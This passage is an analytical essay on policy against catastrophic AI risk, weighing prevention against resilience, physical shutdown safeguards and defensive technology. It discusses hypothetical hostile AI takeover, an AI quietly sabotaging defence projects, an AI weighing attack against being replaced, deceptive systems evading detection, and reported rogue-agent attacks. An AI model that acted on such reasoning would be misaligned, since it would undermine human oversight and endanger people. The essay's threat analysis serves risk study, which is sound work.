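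Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), enough to lower the R of measles from about 15 to 0.83, so the disease would die out. These are rough guesses about future technology, and they are far more optimistic than the results so far from ultraviolet lamps in homes for older people. Buterin also expects constant sequencing of environmental samples to expose a "quiet-spreading" weapon before it reached everyone.

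Buterin is just as hopeful about defending computers. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would do great damage, but once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every program before they release it. People would resist an extremely persuasive AI by having their own AI check what they were told. He thinks it might be enough to give this protection to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

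Buterin says his biological defences do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could wipe out humanity suddenly. Even so, an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

He says his defences work only if local authorities that the hostile AI does not control are in charge of physical security. The AI must also be unable to hack all of those authorities' defences at once or to convince people that they don't need any.

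Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that these conditions fail in the race ending. In that ending, nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the systems that would design the vaccines and filters are also planning the attack. They could run many impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Kokotajlo doubts this would look suspicious enough for a company's staff to agree that something was wrong.

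Tom Davidson, another researcher in the same discussion, suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. This test is sensible and a company could run it today, but it can only reveal neglect of defences that people can think of.

Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be more like a war than the single clean strike in his scenario. He still thought humanity's position would be grim if the company and the government already trusted the hostile AI.

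### The size of the lead

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human goals. He expects the damage a hostile AI can do to depend on how powerful it is compared with everyone else, and uses North Korea as an analogy. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear weapons. Two hundred years ago, those weapons might have let it rule the world, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger.

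He measures power roughly by how much computing each side can use. Societies stay fairly safe today because they spend much more on police and defence than criminals and rogue states spend on attacks. AI would make each side's resources go further. He thinks the balance would hold if the defenders kept a large enough advantage and always reserved enough of their computing for safety.

Barak adds that the effort an attack requires may rise faster than the number of victims, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing as many in small attacks. This is true of bombs but not of contagious diseases, which can spread to the thousandth victim without any more work by the attacker.

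He agrees with the pessimists about one case, writing that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

The result therefore depends partly on how far ahead the leading AI is. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If progress is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. In the worst case, the leader makes a sudden discovery that multiplies its power before anyone else can copy the discovery.

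Suppose capability doubles every T months and the leader is m months ahead. Its capability is then

2^(m/T)

times that of its rival. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Capability is not really a single number, and being 64 times better at research would not make an army 64 times stronger. But the calculation shows why people who expect faster progress are more worried by a short lead.

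Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind the leader would lose, but would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would matter little, because new factories and equipment take years to build. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. Even if capabilities doubled every month, those rivals would be half as capable as the leader.

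### Whose side the other AIs take

Rival AIs of similar capability help only if they are on humanity's side. Lukas Finnveden, who also replied to Buterin, expects that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains among themselves. Another participant thought one of them might instead help people defeat the others in return for a large share of future resources. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce such a deal or check whether the AI meant to keep it.

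Different companies' AIs may also fail in the same way, because the companies use similar training methods and data. Suppose each of five companies has a 50% chance of building a trustworthy AI. If their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. If the same mistake affects all of them, the chance is 50%, the same as with one company.

Even trustworthy AIs might be unable to stop every danger. One critic of Barak expects superintelligence to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. If there were 20 of these, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of handling each, they would have a 36% chance of handling them all. The critic compares the defenders to people in 1825 facing an asteroid, who could not have learned how to deflect it in time, even though deflection is possible.

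Barak replied that he was imagining defenders with the kind of advantage the United States has over North Korea, not a rough match like the one between the United States and Russia. Defenders that far ahead would probably discover most dangerous inventions first and have time to prepare. Their advantage would help much less against something like mirror bacteria, which nobody could recall once a weaker opponent released them.

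Buterin concludes from these arguments that if safety depends on nobody getting far ahead, it becomes riskier to oppose all open-weight models or to help one well-meaning company win the race. Kokotajlo agrees on both points. Buterin also wants to slow down the most advanced AI, perhaps through a treaty on the most powerful computer hardware.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about what kind of defence to prefer. Buterin would mostly "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because a hostile AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy, though some weaker ones may not need to be.

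### Who controls the machines

An AI that killed everyone today would soon run out of electricity, since people operate the power stations, repair the cables and make the spare parts. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the hostile AI attacks only after it has its own factories and solar panels. Until it had these, an AI would need enough people to keep the machines running.

A main point of disagreement is how long this dependence would last. MIRI expects a superintelligence to shorten it with small machines or engineered organisms that build copies of themselves, and warns that they would need fewer doublings to spread everywhere than people expect. If their number doubled every day, a single machine would become more than a billion in 30 days. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine that can do this, and real ones would need materials and energy. If the AI needed ordinary factories instead,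 it would have to build them in plain sight, and people would have years to notice and object.

Gruetzemacher wants to make this dependence last, so that losses of control that would have been irreversible become very damaging but reversible. He draws on researchers at RAND, who argue that engineers can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, rather than having to outsmart a superintelligence. For instance, a computer command can't move a switch that has no connection to a computer.

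Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless a facility under human control regularly renews a coded permission, which built-in hardware would check. Restarting a large power system after a physical shutdown would require two authorised people.

An AI could still try to persuade or deceive those people. The measures are meant to leave it with only methods that may fail or expose it. Gruetzemacher admits that experts would have to work out a complete list of such safeguards, that it is unclear which organisation could do this, and that many of the safeguards would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. If one country made robots without the permission check, for example, an AI could easily get round the check by using those robots.

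### Accidents and opponents

Gruetzemacher divides the cases where people could regain control into accidents and deliberate opposition. In an accident, no system is trying to escape. For example, many AI agents might react to each other faster than people can follow and use up a region's electricity or the money in a market. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the process, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that disconnect them even if the breakers themselves fail.

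An AI that opposes people will adapt to whatever they do. One proposed response is a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which needs approval from a higher authority. Officials would keep each step in place until they had good evidence that the threat was gone.

| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Automatic cut-offs within an organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
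| Serious | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Disruption of networks and of access to computing |
| Extreme | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and industry |

Officials may struggle to tell at first whether an incident is an accident or an AI system working against them. If they mistake such a system for an accident, they may reconnect it within the hour. The opposite mistake may lead them to keep essential services switched off for weeks unnecessarily.

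If copies of a hostile AI survive containment, restoring the network may bring the danger back, and the AI may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher says the surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that governments would accept the cost.

His framework leaves out detection, a serious gap because the pessimists expect a hostile AI to stay hidden. There is some evidence of warning signs. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become a major challenge in safety testing, and treats such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control. However, developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so their staff may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

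### The price of switching everything off

In the worst case, stopping a hostile AI might mean cutting off the networks or power it runs on, and people depend on both. Gruetzemacher expects that a few days without digital infrastructure could break supply chains, and that a large-scale power shutdown could harm billions of people by interrupting their medical care, food and water. Operators would then have to restart the grid, which is hard even when nobody is trying to stop them.

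He proposes that a government should take such a step only when the threat is at least as damaging as the shutdown. In practice it will not know how real the threat is. Let q be the chance that a takeover is really under way, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the number of people the takeover would kill and C the number the shutdown would kill. On average, the shutdown saves lives if

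q × s × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover would kill eight billion people, and that a shutdown would stop it half the time but would itself kill 40 million. Ordering the shutdown would save lives on average if the chance of a takeover was above 1%. But at about 1%, the order would kill 40 million people when no takeover was coming in 99 cases out of 100. It is hard to imagine a leader giving that order, and by the time the evidence was much stronger it might be too late.

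If the country had prepared well enough to reduce the deaths to 400,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01%. A leader who thought there was a 1% chance of a takeover would then have a far stronger case for acting. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks supplies of food, medicine and backup power can reduce existential risk, even though they don't directly affect the AI. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he knows of no state that has acted on their findings.

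Preparation also makes the threat of a shutdown believable, which might deter a hostile AI. Suppose such a system has a 20% chance of winning if it acts now and a 90% chance if it survives another year, but there is a 50% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 45% chance of winning, so it waits. If it is certain to be replaced, it has no reason to wait, and Gruetzemacher also expects systems that are about to be replaced to take large risks. Better defences might lower its chance of winning now from 20% to 2%. A system with nothing to lose could still try, in which case deterrence would have failed, but people would be much more likely to survive the attempt.

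Shutting down AI will probably become more disruptive as companies and governments rely on it for more of their work. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI while they still can. Governments would track the hardware, confine advanced work to monitored sites, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. MIRI says this could also help with smaller accidents, such as AI agents that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet. Using the switch would be much less disruptive than cutting off a country's electricity, but it would work only while the AI was still running at those sites. MIRI's main aim is to use it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

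### Evidence from smaller incidents

After OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, the idea of many AI systems working together against people is less speculative. But people discovered the attack, OpenAI still controlled its computers, and the rest of society kept working. In Gruetzemacher's terms, such incidents are closer to the local end of the scale, where people can isolate the systems responsible, repair the damage and improve their defences before the next attempt.

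More incidents of this kind seem likely, though better monitoring and faster isolation should make them less harmful. Such incidents also count against the idea that AI systems will always hide their abilities until they are sure of winning. When agents attack a company long before they could take over a country, people have a chance to learn from a failure they can survive.

But known incidents are a biased sample. Suppose half of hostile systems are careless and half are patient, and people catch 95% of the careless ones and 5% of the patient ones. Then 95% of the known cases will involve careless systems, and investigators could easily conclude that patient ones are rare. MIRI similarly argues that the first systems to attempt deception are bad at it, so observers may decide too soon that the behaviour is harmless.

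If AI capabilities improve gradually, people may see increasingly skilful attempts to escape control and strengthen their defences after each one, but earlier attempts will be a poor guide if a system's abilities jump between versions. Even with gradual improvement, people would at some point have to rely on their defences against the first system that could defeat them if those defences failed.

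## Does resilience cover only the middle of the range of risks?

If some threats could defeat every defence, it seems natural to divide the work by the size of the harm. Ordinary institutions such as hospitals, police forces and insurers would handle small harms, and resilience would cover moderate ones, such as an epidemic or a long blackout. Only prevention would work for the most extreme harms, such as extinction, because recovery would be impossible.

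People who say resilience covers only the middle of the range of risks claim that it can't stop an extreme event once it is under way, which is probably true of mirror bacteria. They also imply that resilience doesn't make extreme events any rarer. That is more doubtful, because an extreme event may start out as a moderate one that somebody could have stopped.

### A calculation with invented figures

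Suppose small events kill 10,000 people a year, moderate events kill 100,000, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of an event that kills all eight billion people. That last risk averages 8 million deaths a year. Cutting the deaths from small and moderate events by 90% would save 99,000 lives a year, but it would lower the expected total of 8.11 million deaths by only about 1%.

Now suppose half of the extreme events would have grown out of moderate ones, and resilience stops 90% of those. Expected deaths from extreme events then fall by 3.6 million a year, and total expected deaths fall by about 46%.

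| Share of extreme events that grow out of moderate ones | Fall in total expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |

The result also depends on how likely extinction is. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, extreme events would cause 80,000 expected deaths a year. The same 90% cut in the other deaths would lower the total by about 52%, even if no extreme event began as a moderate one. Someone who thinks extinction is that unlikely can favour resilience without knowing how extreme events begin.

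Past disasters are little help in choosing a row of the table, because people classify them by how they ended. If health workers contain an outbreak after 200 deaths, it counts as a small event, although it might otherwise have killed millions.

### Three layers of defence

Another way to divide the work is by stage. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a disaster must get through to cause extinction: prevention, which keeps it from starting; response, which keeps it from becoming global; and resilience, which keeps a global disaster from killing everyone or stopping the survivors from ever recovering. The paper uses "resilience" narrowly, for advantages such as stored food and a population spread across the planet. In AI policy, the word also covers most of what the paper calls response.

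The yearly chance of extinction is then

P × G × E

where P is the chance that a catastrophe starts, G is the chance that it then becomes global, and E is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5% (invented figures), the result is 0.1%, as in the example above.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction, even though halving G removes ten percentage points and halving E removes only 2.5. Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, apply this to choosing projects, saying the best ones do most to proportionally reduce the chance that a disaster gets from one stage to the next, however large or small the risk at that stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that governments should usually put substantial money into all three layers.

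Prevention is a more valuable layer than refuges to somebody who also cares about disasters short of extinction, because preventing a catastrophe saves everyone it would have harmed, whereas a refuge helps only if nearly everyone else dies.

Whether resilience (in the broad sense) can stop an extreme event early depends on how the event grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk "cascading" if it grows through many moderate steps, as when terrorists release a virus that spreads from person to person. Each round of infection gives responders another chance to contain it. Other disasters grow in a few huge steps or are enormous from the start. An order to launch thousands of nuclear weapons, the impact of a large asteroid, or an attack by a hostile AI system that stayed hidden until it could win would leave no moderate stage in which to respond.

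A single average for each layer can hide these differences. Suppose half of the 0.1% chance comes from cascading threats and half from threats that no response could stop. Halving the chance that a cascading threat becomes global would then lower the total chance by 25%, not 50%.

Resilience may still help against a threat that has no moderate stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that poor global governance can weaken the layers of defence without itself threatening extinction. Moderate disasters can also weaken these layers, for instance by occupying staff who would otherwise inspect laboratories or negotiate an AI treaty. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) argues that a civilisation that copes well with catastrophes will also have more resources, coordination and foresight to deal with extinction threats. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

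Resilience to one disaster can also conflict with resilience to another. A country that cut itself off to keep out a pandemic might be unable to import replacements for transformers damaged by a solar storm. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places would cope best with global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, partly because of its isolation, but it would still need trade and help from other countries.

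### The case for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want resilience to be the overarching approach to catastrophic AI risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because people have to build products, reorganise their work and learn which uses are safe.

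Narayanan and Kapoor think that extreme failures would come after smaller ones, because organisations usually test a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They also expect defences against human attackers, such as better security for power grids, to help against AI systems that act against their users' wishes.

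Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by such a system a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of nuclear war different, because it depends on events that nobody can predict, even with more research.

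They would therefore object to using the calculation with invented figures to set policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

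Most of their proposals would be useful whether AI turned out to be like electricity or far more dangerous. These include having governments protect the free press and fair labour markets, hire more technical experts and require AI companies to be open about their work. The proposals also include early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining proposals are riskier. They want to encourage competition, open models and a variety of regulators, so that society doesn't depend on a few companies or on one agency's judgement. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government can't recall model weights that a company has already published, so being ready to change course offers less protection for open models than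 it seems to.

### The case that there may be only one chance

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. There might then be few moderate failures to learn from, or too little time to learn from them. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group warns of a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

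In its reply, the AI Futures Project disputes the idea that caution will slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use simple statistical tools to make predictions about people. The AI Futures Project answers that the least cautious users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. It adds that a major social network's chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took the chatbot down, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

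The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk, because forecasters disagree about the chance of nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, many people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too uncertain to worry about, but the virus was already spreading exponentially, so waiting for certainty would have meant acting too late. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people act on their best estimate rather than treat a very uncertain risk as zero.

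Most ordinary security works because criminals usually have limited skill and many other targets. The AI Futures Project compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which would get around a good password. It concludes that the only reliable protection is to avoid creating such an enemy by giving AI systems the right goals from the start.

The rogue agents of 2026 give each side some support. Their break-ins were a moderate failure, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to come first. But the agents came from leading companies that were supposed to be testing them safely, which counts against the idea that organisations will keep AI away from dangerous tasks until it proves reliable.

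The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less about policy than about the future. It supports many of the same measures, including openness, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and describes the pair as about "75% allies".

### Restrictions and bans

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) partly agrees with both sides. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he thinks the economic evidence so far mostly fits the view that AI is a normal technology. Economic growth is average, unemployment is low, and employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed vulnerable. But he also takes seriously the possibility that AI will build better AI, whereas cars, he notes, changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

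According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson concludes that the dangers justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. The best argument for this is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow process of adoption. A hospital may need years to start using a new model safely, while a criminal can use it against the hospital on the day it comes out. The slow pace of AI's effects on jobs is therefore little reason to expect that its effects on security will also be slow.

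Kapoor and Narayanan agree about the attacker's speed. They object that Thompson doesn't say what the restrictions would be, and they suggest three ways to judge how extraordinary a restriction is:

- whether it responds to a predicted harm or to one that has already happened
- whether it falls on the people who cause the harm or on others, such as companies whose products criminals misuse
- whether it goes through the normal democratic process or relies on emergency powers

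A president's decree banning a model before anyone had misused it would be extraordinary on all three counts. An international treaty that parliaments had debated and ratified would be extraordinary on only the first two. People who accept that AI is unusually dangerous can therefore still insist on the normal process.

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the overly broad first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to put any information about making bombs on the internet. The law Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI would set a pattern for every later technology with dangerous uses. But a vague essay about a powerful law and a bill that Congress narrowed before passing are weak evidence that restrictions always grow.

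David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, goes much further than Thompson. Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence in about five years and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

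Taken literally, this is true only in futures where humanity goes extinct. If the chance of extinction is 60% (an invented figure), resilience could still save many lives in the other 40% of futures, and protect people from lesser disasters in the meantime. Krueger also accepts that other measures may reduce the risk of extinction, though not to an acceptable level. His argument is better understood as one about priorities. If a ban would lower the risk from 60% to 10%, and resilience would lower it only to 54%, the ban should come first.

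Resilience would still be useful after a successful ban, because somebody might break the ban in secret and criminals could still use models built before it. If countries refuse to agree on a ban, a reduction of six percentage points would be extremely valuable. Krueger's case for putting the ban first therefore depends heavily on whether governments would agree to one and enforce it.

### Resilience as a national advantage

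In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that governments that won't slow down for safety might still invest in resilience to beat their rivals. He expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine.

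Jackson deliberately leaves out extinction and a world of abundance with few problems, and considers four futures in between. In all four, AI brings large benefits, but the harm from its accidents, misuse and side effects ranges from a small part of those benefits to much more than all of them. A country that develops advanced AI later but suffers less damage from it could eventually overtake the country that developed it first.

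In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up suffers 5% less damage than the winner. If AI brings the winner benefits worth 100 units a year and causes damage worth 96, the winner gains 4 units a year. The runner-up starts getting the same benefits three years later but suffers damage of only 91.2, so it gains 8.8 units a year. Its total gain overtakes the winner's five and a half years after the winner started. If the winner's damage were 102 units a year, the winner would lose 2 units a year, and the runner-up, with damage of 96.9, would gain 3.1.

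The advantage is much smaller if AI causes little damage. If AI caused the winner only 20 units of damage a year, it would cause the runner-up 19, and the runner-up would need 243 years to catch up. Resilience therefore gives a country a large advantage only if the damage from AI nearly equals or exceeds the benefits.

Jackson's proposals would also stop some moderate disasters from growing. He compares AI accidents to fires and wants firebreaks to keep them from spreading. A company could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake leads to dozens of unwanted orders instead of thousands. Data centre operators could learn to switch off one customer's misbehaving AI without disconnecting other customers. Utilities could keep the ability to operate without AI. But because accidents spread between companies, a company may see little point in protecting itself if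 its suppliers don't, so governments might have to coordinate these protections.

This argument is practical because it appeals to governments that care more about winning than safety. But if they see resilience mainly as a way to win, they may use the protection it provides to take more risks.

### Does a safety net encourage a higher climb?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she fell, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now.

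They argue that AI safety may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

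It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They don't apply it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist would reject the first premise because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, it might fall behind briefly, and that could be enough for a failure. These arguments give good reason to doubt that failure can be put off forever, but weaker reason to be certain that it will happen. If it isn't certain, precautions that make failure less likely might be enough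 to avoid it altogether.

Resilience reduces the damage after a failure, so it is more like a net under a climber than like the chalk on the climber's hands. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to developing an antiviral drug for someone an AI system is about to infect. However, they argue that measures of this kind can also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI first fails, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 5 (25 units) or year 15 (225 units), the average damage is 125 units, although the average date is still year 10.

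Resilience can also do harm if it encourages companies to develop more powerful AI. If resilience cuts the damage from any failure by 60%, and damage grows in proportion to the power of AI, the benefit would be cancelled if AI were 2.5 times as powerful when it first failed as it would have been without resilience. If damage grows with the square of that power, AI would need to be only about 1.6 times as powerful. Governments can therefore judge the danger of complacency partly by how much faster companies develop AI when people feel protected, but nobody has measured this.

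Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. But once a levee keeps out ordinary floods, people build more houses behind it, so a rare flood that gets over the top can do more damage than before.

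AI companies may be more like house builders than drivers, because most of the harm from a reckless AI company would fall on other people, whereas a reckless driver risks his own life. If resilience reduced that harm, voters might also put less pressure on AI companies to be careful.

One remedy is to keep learning from failures that resilience has made harmless. If a hospital's backups work so well that an AI attack disrupts it for only an hour, the hospital should still report the attack, and regulators should treat it as seriously as if the backups had failed. Governments could also set limits on AI development and not loosen them when defences improve. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures help enough to justify a higher climb. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips.

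### Dividing the budget

Suppose a government has ten units to divide between prevention and resilience, and that both have diminishing returns. Spending p units on prevention reduces the risk it can affect to 1/(1 + p) of its original level, so one unit halves the risk and three units cut it to a quarter. Resilience works the same way with r units. If each can affect all of the risk, the share that remains is

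1 / ((1 + p) × (1 + r))

This is smallest with five units on each, which leaves about 2.8% of the original risk. If resilience can affect only a share f of the risk, because the rest comes from events with no moderate stage, the remaining share is

((1 − f) + f / (1 + r)) / (1 + p)

The best split between prevention and resilience moves away from whichever one can affect only part of the risk.

| Assumption | Best split (prevention : resilience) | Risk that remains |
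|---|---|---|
| Both can affect all of the risk | 5 : 5 | 2.8% |
| Resilience can affect only half | 8.4 : 1.6 | 7.4% |
| Resilience can affect a tenth or less | about 10 : 0 | 9.1% |
| Prevention can affect only half | 1.6 : 8.4 | 7.4% |

Nobody in this debate has given such figures, but their views roughly fit different rows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to fund every layer is closest to the even split. The AI Futures Project's view fits a split that leans towards prevention, and Krueger's fits one that spends almost everything on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI would leak, so their view fits the last row. Jackson wants to gain an economic advantage, not to reduce the risk of extinction, so he would spend on resilience until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of damage.

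A government that doesn't know which row is right can compare how much risk would remain if it chose wrongly. If it splits the money evenly and either prevention or resilience turns out to affect only half of the risk, 9.7% of the risk remains, compared with 7.4% at best. If it instead spends 8.4 units on whichever turns out to affect only half of the risk, about 21% remains. An even split is therefore sensible for somebody who can't decide whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their critics are right, but not for somebody who is fairly sure that Krueger is right.

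The calculation counts only the risk of extinction. In the earlier example, resilience and better institutions also saved 99,000 people a year from smaller disasters. A government would have good reason to pay for these measures even if they did nothing to prevent extinction.

Thompson's restrictions or Krueger's ban would need inspectors and diplomats, but most of the burden would fall on people who lost the benefits of better AI. Resilience costs governments much more money than these measures would, but restricts people much less. A government could therefore buy respirators and fund early warning without giving up any restrictions on AI.

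The two approaches conflict over open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to promote and many advocates of prevention want to limit. The AI Futures Project thinks this conflict is exaggerated. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and it expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do. But open models have recently caught up with the leading models at hacking within months, so a government that waited until the leading companies reached dangerous capabilities would have very little time to decide what to do about open models.
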